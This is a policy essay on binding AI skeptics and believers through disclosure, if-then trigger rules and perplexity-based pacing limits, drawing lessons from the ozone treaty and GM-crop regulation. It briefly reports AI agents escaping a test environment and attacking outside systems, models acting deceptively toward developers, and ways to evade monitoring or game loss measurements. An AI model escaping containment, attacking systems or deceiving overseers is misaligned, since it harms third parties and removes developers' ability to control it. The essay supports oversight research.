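A legislature can require developers to disclose what they are building, test it and report incidents. Casper and his colleagues, who fear delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the catastrophe will happen, both favor several of these duties, because each side expects the results to support its view. California's SB 53 already imposes some of them.

Anthropic offers a voluntary version in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The outside evaluators whom Amodei promised to admit are to monitor measures like these. A doubter could use such figures to test Amodei's account of why progress has accelerated, which would look weaker if AI turned out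 to be doing little of the research.

But evidence can settle a dispute only if both sides can see it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A skeptical reader therefore has to take METR's word for much of the argument.

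Commercial secrecy is a legitimate concern here. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's training figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. A government could let an official body see everything in confidence, but then doubters would have to trust that body. Letting doubters nominate some of its members might help, much as fishing crews help produce the science used to regulate them when they collect data for stock assessments.

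Access may not be enough either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Disclosure rules alone also restrain nobody, because a developer could report every alarming result on time and carry on as before unless the law specifies in advance what must happen next.

### Trigger rules

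A trigger rule specifies what must happen once a condition is met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such rules for AI in 2023, calls them *if-then commitments* in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place.

Karnofsky's main example is a rule about chemical and biological weapons. It applies once a model can advise a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. The developer could then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and would have to store it where thieves were highly unlikely to reach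 the weights. A developer that could not do both would not be allowed to deploy the model or even keep it.

A rule that requires safeguards only if tests find a dangerous capability may appeal to people with opposite expectations. Those who think the capability is close expect the rule to bring important safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come expect to pay for little more than the tests. The two groups only have to agree that safeguards would be needed if the capability appeared.

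Nobody can test for this trigger directly, because that would mean letting volunteers try to build weapons. Evaluators instead set easier tasks, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on an easy task would probably do badly on the real one. Good results are harder to interpret, since the model may have memorized similar questions. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when the tests show a model getting near the trigger.

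### A trigger rule in numbers

In an invented example, an immediate restriction would cost a developer $100 million a year. Under a trigger rule, the developer would spend $3 million a year on tests and face the restriction only if a model showed the capability named in the rule. A doubter puts the chance of that happening this year at 2%, and a believer puts it at 60%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the restriction costs the full $100 million in any year when a model shows the capability.

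The doubter expects signing to cost 3 + (0.02 × 100) = $5 million, while the believer expects 3 + (0.6 × 100) = $63 million. Both prefer signing to the immediate restriction. The believer also gives up no safety if a model without the capability is harmless and the tests always find the capability in time.

Real tests can miss things. The last two rows of the table assume that the tests miss a dangerous capability 5% of the time, that a missed capability always leads to a disaster, and that the immediate restriction would have prevented it. Both people count the whole loss as their own.

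| Rule | Doubter's expected cost | Believer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate restriction | $100 million | $100 million |
| Trigger rule with perfect tests | $5 million | $63 million |
| Trigger rule with imperfect tests, $1 billion disaster | $5.9 million | $90 million |
| Trigger rule with imperfect tests, $10 billion disaster | $14.9 million | $360 million |

If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the believer would prefer the restriction now to a trigger rule. If it would cost $1 trillion, the believer would accept the trigger rule instead only if the tests missed fewer than about one dangerous model in 16,000. No evaluator can promise that, so trigger rules are better suited to serious but limited harms than to human extinction, unless the believer has no chance of getting anything stronger.

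The doubter also needs another reason to sign, since signing costs $5 million and having no rule costs nothing. The most likely reason is fear of a costlier rule. If there is more than a 5% chance that the legislature will otherwise impose the $100 million restriction, signing has the lower expected cost. Public alarm can create that fear without changing the doubter's mind about the hazard.

A trigger rule can also help distinguish sincere from strategic doubt. Someone who calls the danger imaginary in public but privately gives the trigger a 60% chance expects to pay $63 million, not $5 million, and so has much more reason to fight over the threshold. Fighting over it is only a hint of strategic doubt, because a sincere doubter may also object to the threshold, for example because the tests could give a false alarm.

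### How the bargain fails

If the parties don't define a trigger precisely, they only postpone their disagreement. In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop making the chemicals suspected of damaging the ozone layer if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but it did not specify what evidence would count as reputable. The required response can also be vague. According to Karnofsky, Google DeepMind's safety framework as of 2024 named dangerous levels of capability but let the company decide case by case which safeguards each one required. The company said it intended to make the framework more specific.

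The bargain is also weak if the developer runs the tests. A model that seems incapable may succeed when someone phrases the request differently, gives it extra tools or trains it a little further. Finding this out takes skilled people and time. A developer that doesn't believe in the hazard already has little reason to search thoroughly, and under a trigger rule a short search also helps it avoid the restriction. Karnofsky thinks the success of if-then commitments will probably depend on whether qualified outside auditors emerge and whether governments turn the commitments into regulation.

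Companies may also move a threshold when they reach it. Karnofsky accepts that an early voluntary commitment might let a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme was close to building more capable models. Without such an escape clause, careful companies could fall behind careless ones. But a company that wanted to be released would itself judge how close its rival was.

Even without a formal change, people can get used to what once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that someone could have written in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and development has continued. These triggers are hypothetical, so nobody broke a promise, but something similar happened at Didion Milling, where managers came to see small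 fires as normal.

Finally, the harm may come before the trigger. A capability can appear between two tests, or after the last one, when engineers improve a finished model. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have stopped the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems while the company was still running them internally. Karnofsky also warns that if-then commitments work poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single test result marks when they become serious.

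### Rules that end, and rules that let a company choose its method

Doubters can more easily accept a precaution if they know they can get rid of it. An expiry clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so believers must assemble a majority to keep the rule. A review clause requires lawmakers to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force if they do nothing, so doubters need a majority to end it.

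For the doubter in the example, an immediate restriction that expires after three years costs at most $300 million, unless lawmakers renew it. Believers also have reason to want a review, because a rule that nobody could revise would keep flawed tests and safeguards in place. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of those then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

The weakness of an expiry date is that a rule could lapse a year before the hazard arrives, and lawmakers could not reverse the resulting catastrophe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that ending a limit may also be dangerous in itself. They describe an *overhang*, a stock of better training methods that companies discover during a limit but can't yet use. When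 the limit ends, a company could apply them all at once and quickly return to something close to its old path. Before then, someone could leak or steal the methods. Loosening the limit in small steps would reduce the jump.

An *equivalence clause* deals with a different complaint, that the prescribed safeguard is the wrong one. The rule states a goal, and a company may use its own method if it shows that the method meets the goal as well as the prescribed safeguard would. The EU's AI Act has such a clause for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. If they don't follow an approved code of practice, they may show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

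Karnofsky's weapons example has the same structure. A developer could train its model to refuse dangerous requests, use another AI to watch for them, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. An outside *red team*, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards, would approve them only if it failed to get weapons advice from the model. A doubter could therefore choose the cheapest method that works, but the test also rewards methods that merely get past the red team, just as New Zealand's standards rewarded building materials that merely passed inspection. Inspectors in New Zealand could later see the mildew, but nobody can count the catastrophes a safeguard has prevented.

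### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something close to a trigger rule for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the proposal's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

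Altman and Brockman want shared rules because a developer that is careful on its own falls behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". But as Constantin notes, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

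They do suggest a measure, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

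Pachocki argues that new capabilities mainly come from better prediction. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026) quotes his proposal in full. Under it, developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's checks of a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

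A doubter could agree to measure perplexity without admitting that anything is dangerous. But doubters generally expect models to keep getting better at predicting text, so they would expect to hit a perplexity limit. Karnofsky's trigger is easier for them to accept because they may think the weapons adviser or runaway AI that would set it off will never exist. The burden of a perplexity limit depends on how long developers, once they hit it, take to reach the monitoring milestone. Jensen Huang, who regards safety as mainly an engineering problem, ought to expect a short wait, but he would probably still want to know exactly what counts as reaching the milestone before agreeing to stop.

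Believers have raised most of the technical objections. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16. Their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second model looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

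Cheating is a harder problem. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens in that text. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in how a company trains its models. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see what it could really do.

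Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the comparisons he used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

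Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which is the overhang problem again.

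Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike a measure that, in a naive comparison, would put it closer to the limit than OpenAI. That motive does not discredit the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, because both are OpenAI's models. Kaplan also doesn't oppose all limits, and would track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues likewise think a perplexity limit would be incomplete but still worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

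Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, instead of measuring the resulting models. Companies would then try to relabel that work. Counting everything a company does would prevent this, but Westover and Sheffield want to leave room for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models. They look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way even if they disagreed about whether a given activity speeds up AI. In unclear cases, they would count the activity as capabilities work, which a doubter would see as a needless burden.

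*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) offers doubters a broader argument against relying on technical properties such as a model's size or computing power. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor stand-ins for the harms people care about. Wang and colleagues would mostly regulate particular uses and their effects instead. That works well for hiring or lending, where the harm comes from how someone uses a model, but it would not help much with a model that causes harm before anyone has put it to use.

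### Objections from both sides

Many believers think such rules delay the most important action. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* discusses a treaty based on if-then commitments, which would take effect once an AI system showed a capability that countries had agreed to treat as a red line. One critic responds by asking whether this means countries should "race to the brink" and hope they can stop there. Larsen and colleagues want AI progress to slow now because they consider today's control methods, security and public preparation inadequate.

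Such a believer might still sign if a doubting government would block anything stronger. In the example of the $10 billion disaster, the believer expects to lose $6 billion with no rule and $360 million under a trigger rule with imperfect tests. However, a weak rule could make legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. Larsen and colleagues consider this risk for the perplexity limit and think the benefit of having a real standard to build on most likely outweighs it.

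Doubters fear that regulators will build on the first rule, turning a duty to report into a duty to ask permission once they have the staff and records to run a licensing system. The advocates' own plans give doubters grounds for this fear. Karnofsky's 2024 timetable moves from voluntary commitments to industry standards and outside audits, and then to regulation. He thinks governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

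A threshold can offer doubters some protection. In a 2023 statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever warned against applying the same standards to "technology far below this bar". Legislators could write that limit into the law by stating that nobody needs a license to build a model below the threshold, and they could give the reporting duties an expiry date. A later legislature could still lower the threshold, so doubters would have to judge whether fighting the first rule would protect them better than helping to write it.

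## Ozone: whether companies complied because they came to believe

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. Scientists suspected CFCs of destroying the ozone layer, and DuPont had spent eleven years arguing against restrictions. In 1986 its managers decided to help write the rule instead. That September the company came out in favor of an international limit, while still maintaining that current emissions posed no immediate danger. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. If companies have to believe in a hazard before they will obey a costly rule against it, the ozone record should show that they believed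 before they complied.

### Why an honest chemist could doubt the theory

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn, are not poisonous and react with almost nothing. That stability is also what makes them dangerous. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. Two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out in 1974 what would happen to them. The gas would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break off a chlorine atom, which would then take part in two reactions:

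Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, and people living under a thinner layer would get more skin cancer and cataracts.

Chemists could check each reaction in a laboratory, but nobody had measured any loss of ozone in the sky, so estimates of the danger depended on crude computer models. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, reports that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light take place in the stratosphere, and that most models included about 150 or fewer of them. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It later roughly halved that estimate, as Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem*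 reported, and by 1983 the estimate had fallen to 2–4%. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that the science became less certain during these years. Someone who doubted the hazard in 1983 therefore had better grounds than someone who doubted it in 1975.

Much of the industry's early response was hostile to the researchers. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes personal attacks, blacklisting, and a trade magazine that suggested Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. DuPont also paid for research that could have proved it wrong, which is a sign of sincerity, but that research gave the company a reason to ask Congress for two or three years' delay.

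In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because none included the reactions on ice particles in very cold polar clouds. The doubters had been right that the models were unreliable, but they had not expected the models to underestimate the loss.

### From the pledge to the phase-out

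DuPont's public position changed in two steps, eighteen months apart.

| Date | DuPont's stated view of the hazard | Its position on rules |
|---|---|---|
| June 1975 | Unproven | Wait for research; stop production if "reputable evidence" shows a health hazard |
| 1980 | Unproven | Oppose new US limits through an industry alliance |
| September 1986 | No immediate danger at current emissions, but no known safe rate of growth | Support an international limit |
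| March 4, 1988 | Evidence does not justify dramatic cuts | Keep to the Montreal Protocol |
| March 24, 1988 | Ozone loss is worse than expected | End production completely |

The pledge appeared in a *New York Times* advertisement on June 30, 1975, according to Greenpeace (1997), which campaigned against the company. Greenpeace also cites a trade magazine that quoted DuPont's chairman two weeks later as calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish". If the quote is accurate, he probably made the promise expecting never to have to keep it.

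Consumer brands began dropping CFCs before regulators required it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans, and that other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By the time the federal government banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978, almost every American company had already switched. The substitutes were cheap, so companies could comply without much faith in the science. But European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont learned from this that a purely national rule helped its foreign rivals.

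In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure to regulate soon faded, as the Academy's estimates of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

In June 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole and with CFC sales growing again, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. In September, DuPont published a position statement signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division. Glas repeated that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard",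 but he now argued that resolving the uncertainties could take decades and that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, so it would be "prudent to limit" emissions in the meantime.

DuPont's managers had changed their beliefs only in part. They still denied that CFCs were doing harm, but they no longer expected research to settle the question in time, an outcome whose probability is *q* in the earlier calculation about waiting. The company therefore supported a treaty before it accepted that CFCs posed a present danger, though not before it accepted that they could pose a future one.

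Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs over about a decade. Within weeks, research aircraft flying into the ozone hole had found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the two reactions), strong evidence that CFCs were responsible.

On February 22, 1988, three US senators challenged DuPont to honor its old pledge. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only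 member from industry. It is unclear how much Heckert knew of the panel's findings when he wrote his letter. McFarland and Steed then recommended ending almost all production. Senior managers accepted the recommendation within a week, and DuPont announced the phase-out on March 24.

Because the pledge had no defined trigger, DuPont decided for itself for nearly thirteen years whether it applied. But the pledge also gave the senators a commitment to hold the company to. DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, they skipped the office of Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter, when they went to the Senate to explain the new policy.

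### Profit, persuasion and technology

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's conduct mainly by profit and fear of stricter regulation. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, because the aerosol ban had left American factories with spare capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to be hard for smaller companies to make. But customers would not pay that price while the old chemicals were available, so the substitutes would sell only if governments restricted the old chemicals. Steed and the director of the Alliance also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. An international limit would be looser and would also bind the Europeans.

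This accounts well for 1986, when DuPont backed a rule against a danger it still described as remote. Some writers also claim that DuPont already had the substitutes. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading substitutes, and comparing them with counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400% relative to their earlier level, or by 135% under a second statistical method. The increase was gradual, but if companies had been hiding a breakthrough, they should have filed a burst of patents as soon as the treaty was signed.

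Pielke thinks commercial opportunity did much to win DuPont over, and notes that in 1980 the company had patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute. The two accounts are compatible. Chemists knew the molecules, but they still had to test them for toxicity, build factories and adapt equipment. DuPont estimated in 1986 that this would take about five years, and its managers were relying on their own laboratories to succeed.

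Profit is a weaker explanation for the reversal in March 1988. A company that wanted a market for substitutes had no obvious reason to refuse a phase-out on March 4 and then embrace it on March 24. Maxwell and Briscoe answer that the real decision dated from 1986 and that the panel's report only brought it forward. They also mention that DuPont's vice president for external affairs warned colleagues that if they hesitated, a rival would announce first and take the credit.

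Haas, who drew on more than thirty-five interviews, gives the central role to a network of atmospheric researchers and sympathetic officials in several countries. In his account, they gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and won over the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for everyone else. McFarland's role best supports this account, since he helped write the panel's report and then took its conclusions to his employer. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision that week. Abbotts (1990), in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, recounts that Glas told the *New York Times* he was doing something important and "it felt good". Executives have good reason to describe their motives this way, but the speed of the reversal suggests that the evidence mattered.

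The scientists' influence cannot explain why companies that read the same report reacted differently. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, observes that the findings were not conclusive and did not prescribe any policy. DuPont could have insisted that a 50% cut was a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs continued to do. Scientific agreement also cannot explain what happened in 1986, when researchers were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole.

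Falkner is more interested in how a 50% cut became a complete ban. He argues that once the treaty existed, companies' technology decisions determined what negotiators believed was possible. The contrast between two industries supports him. Electronics manufacturers had called CFC-113, their cleaning solvent, essential. They then found they could clean circuit boards with other products or redesign the process to make cleaning unnecessary. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In refrigeration and air conditioning, however, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

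Both industries were subject to the same treaty and had the same science, so the cost of switching probably explains the difference better than belief does. An environmental manager at one electronics company explained its early move by saying that "the writing was on the wall", which refers to regulation rather than ozone. Andersen and colleagues report that refrigeration and air-conditioning companies disputed the science until 1988. The industry that found switching hardest was also slow to believe, as one would expect if the cost of a safeguard makes companies more likely to disbelieve in the hazard.

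Falkner's account starts too late to explain why producers accepted a treaty at all, and Dugoua's patent counts suggest that much of the technology was a response to the treaty. But Falkner does draw attention to companies that are better test cases than DuPont. Atochem, the French producer, opposed the Protocol until the negotiations ended. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain was slow to accept the science even after governments had signed, according to Andersen and colleagues. Both companies nevertheless competed to develop substitutes, so neither had to be convinced first. However, by 1988 the evidence was changing almost as quickly as the rules, and nobody knows how long they would have cooperated if it had instead suggested there was no hazard.

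Belief may also have followed compliance. Once DuPont had committed to substitutes, it stopped emphasizing scientific uncertainty and began to warn about the risks of delay. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. Soon afterwards the company planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because it was worried about the air conditioners in 140 million cars.

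DuPont still opposed some regulation. It lobbied to protect HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do, and helped win them a long reprieve. Changing its mind about CFCs also put little of its business at risk, because they brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of its revenue. A frontier developer asked to give up its main product would stand to lose a much larger share.

### What held doubtful governments

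The Protocol's negotiators also had to bind governments that doubted the danger or thought it was someone else's problem, and their strongest instrument was trade restrictions. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and threatened to restrict goods made with them, such as electronics. A country that stayed out could be exempted if it showed that it was meeting the limits anyway, so it could avoid the penalty without accepting that CFCs were dangerous. This is close to the self-enforcing treaty that Barrett describes. According to Andersen and colleagues, the Protocol had force from the start because almost all the major producing countries had signed. It could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for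 two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

Developing countries had a different complaint. They used little of the world's CFCs but wanted refrigerators, and rich countries had caused most of the problem. The Protocol gave those that used few CFCs per person ten extra years to comply. When Europe and the United States agreed on faster cuts in March 1989, developing countries objected to both the cost of substitutes and the uncertainty of the science, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The agreement reached in London in 1990 addressed only the cost. Rich countries set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra expense of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. That suggests money had been the larger obstacle, although the scientific case had also become stronger by then.

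Expert panels supplied a common set of facts. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, organized four in 1988, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. He admitted only qualified experts and published their findings without political censorship. Engineers from industry and the military sat on the technology panel, so the regulated parties helped produce the evidence. But Tolba preferred people whose organizations had already promised to give up CFCs. A doubter could fairly call the panel biased, though its defenders could answer that its job was to judge what was feasible and that these were the people who had tried. In 1989 the panel concluded that the world could cut its use of the five main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000.

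Anyone who had accepted the 1987 treaty as a modest compromise soon faced stricter rules. Tolba told delegates that the most important conclusion of the panels' reports was that the Protocol "must be strengthened", according to UNEP's *Final Report*. In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority could tighten the timetable for every member, including those that voted against. The fear that regulators will build on a first rule was therefore justified here. Even so, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no country has used its right to withdraw. Countries that left would have lost trade, and poorer ones would also have lost money. There was also less CFC business left to defend each year.

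Members that fell behind were offered help before punishment. A committee of ten governments examined cases of non-compliance, and countries could report themselves. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members tied financial aid to a new timetable and to limits on Russian exports of CFCs, and Russia closed its last production lines in 2000. They backed the offer with the threat of withdrawing treaty privileges, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. But the Russian government was short of money, so its case shows little about how the procedure would have dealt with a government that rejected the science.

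Some American politicians did reject the science on ozone. In September 1995 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the ozone threat was real. Two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, had introduced bills to repeal or postpone the American ban. When Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry a few weeks later for their work on ozone, DeLay called it the "Nobel Appeasement Prize". The bills failed, and the ban took effect at the beginning of 1996. The timing had worked against the bills, since the large producers had already built their new factories and would have lost from a reversal. Disbelief continued after the ban took effect. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, Lieberman's critique from an American free-market think tank, still put "crisis" in quotation marks.

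### Smuggled refrigerant and the return of CFC-11

The phase-out created a black market. The United States taxed CFCs, partly to capture the extra profit that producers would make as supplies shrank, and by 1995 the tax had reached $5.35 a pound. A smuggler avoided about $160 in tax on a 30-pound cylinder. Smugglers could still get CFCs from factories in Russia and in developing countries, the latter operating under the grace period that had brought doubtful governments into the treaty. Some smugglers labeled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to trade. The United Nations Environment Programme later estimated that by 1996 illegal shipments made up 12–20% of world trade in ozone-depleting substances.

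Much of the smuggled gas went into old car air conditioners. A driver who bought it may well have accepted the science on ozone and preferred a cheap refill to an expensive conversion. The trade shrank as old equipment wore out and more countries stopped production.

A larger violation came to light in 2018. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010 of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues found that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been if those reports were accurate. They calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, an increase of roughly 25%. Old foam and discarded refrigerators leak CFC-11, but probably not enough to explain the rise, so someone was apparently making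 it again.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, mostly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, accounting for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The team could not locate the rest because much of the world had no monitoring station close enough. Foam makers told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

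China's government had accepted the treaty and taken money from its fund, so disbelief at the top was not the problem. Its inspectors had missed the factories, and other governments had relied on official production figures that showed nothing wrong. Scientists discovered the violation only because they could measure the gas in the air without anyone's permission. Chinese authorities then inspected foam companies and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2018 average, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase.

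## Genetically modified crops: what happens when the doubters are never persuaded

The evidence against CFCs grew stronger while companies were deciding whether to give them up, but the evidence against genetically modified (GM) crops grew weaker. Breeders create these crops by altering a plant's genes in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Most GM crops on sale either survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving new ones because they feared harm to health and the environment. American exporters, seed companies and many farmers never believed the crops were dangerous, and later scientific reviews largely agreed with them about food safety. Most of the European restrictions are still in force, and growers who consider them baseless have given up useful crops to satisfy European buyers.

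### What the reviews found about safety

For the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), an expert committee reviewed the crops' first twenty years, drawing on more than 900 publications, according to a National Academies brief. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale posed a different risk to human health from conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems.

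Part of the health evidence was a comparison of disease records from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those from Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. If the food caused cancer, obesity or allergies on a large scale, the rates on the two continents should have diverged after the crops arrived, but the committee saw no such pattern.

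A comparison of whole populations would probably miss a small effect, or one that takes forty years to appear, and the committee acknowledged that such effects are hard to detect. Many of the animal feeding experiments were also small. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the committee warned against sweeping statements about GM food. A finding about one insect-resistant maize is little evidence about a future plant with a different gene.

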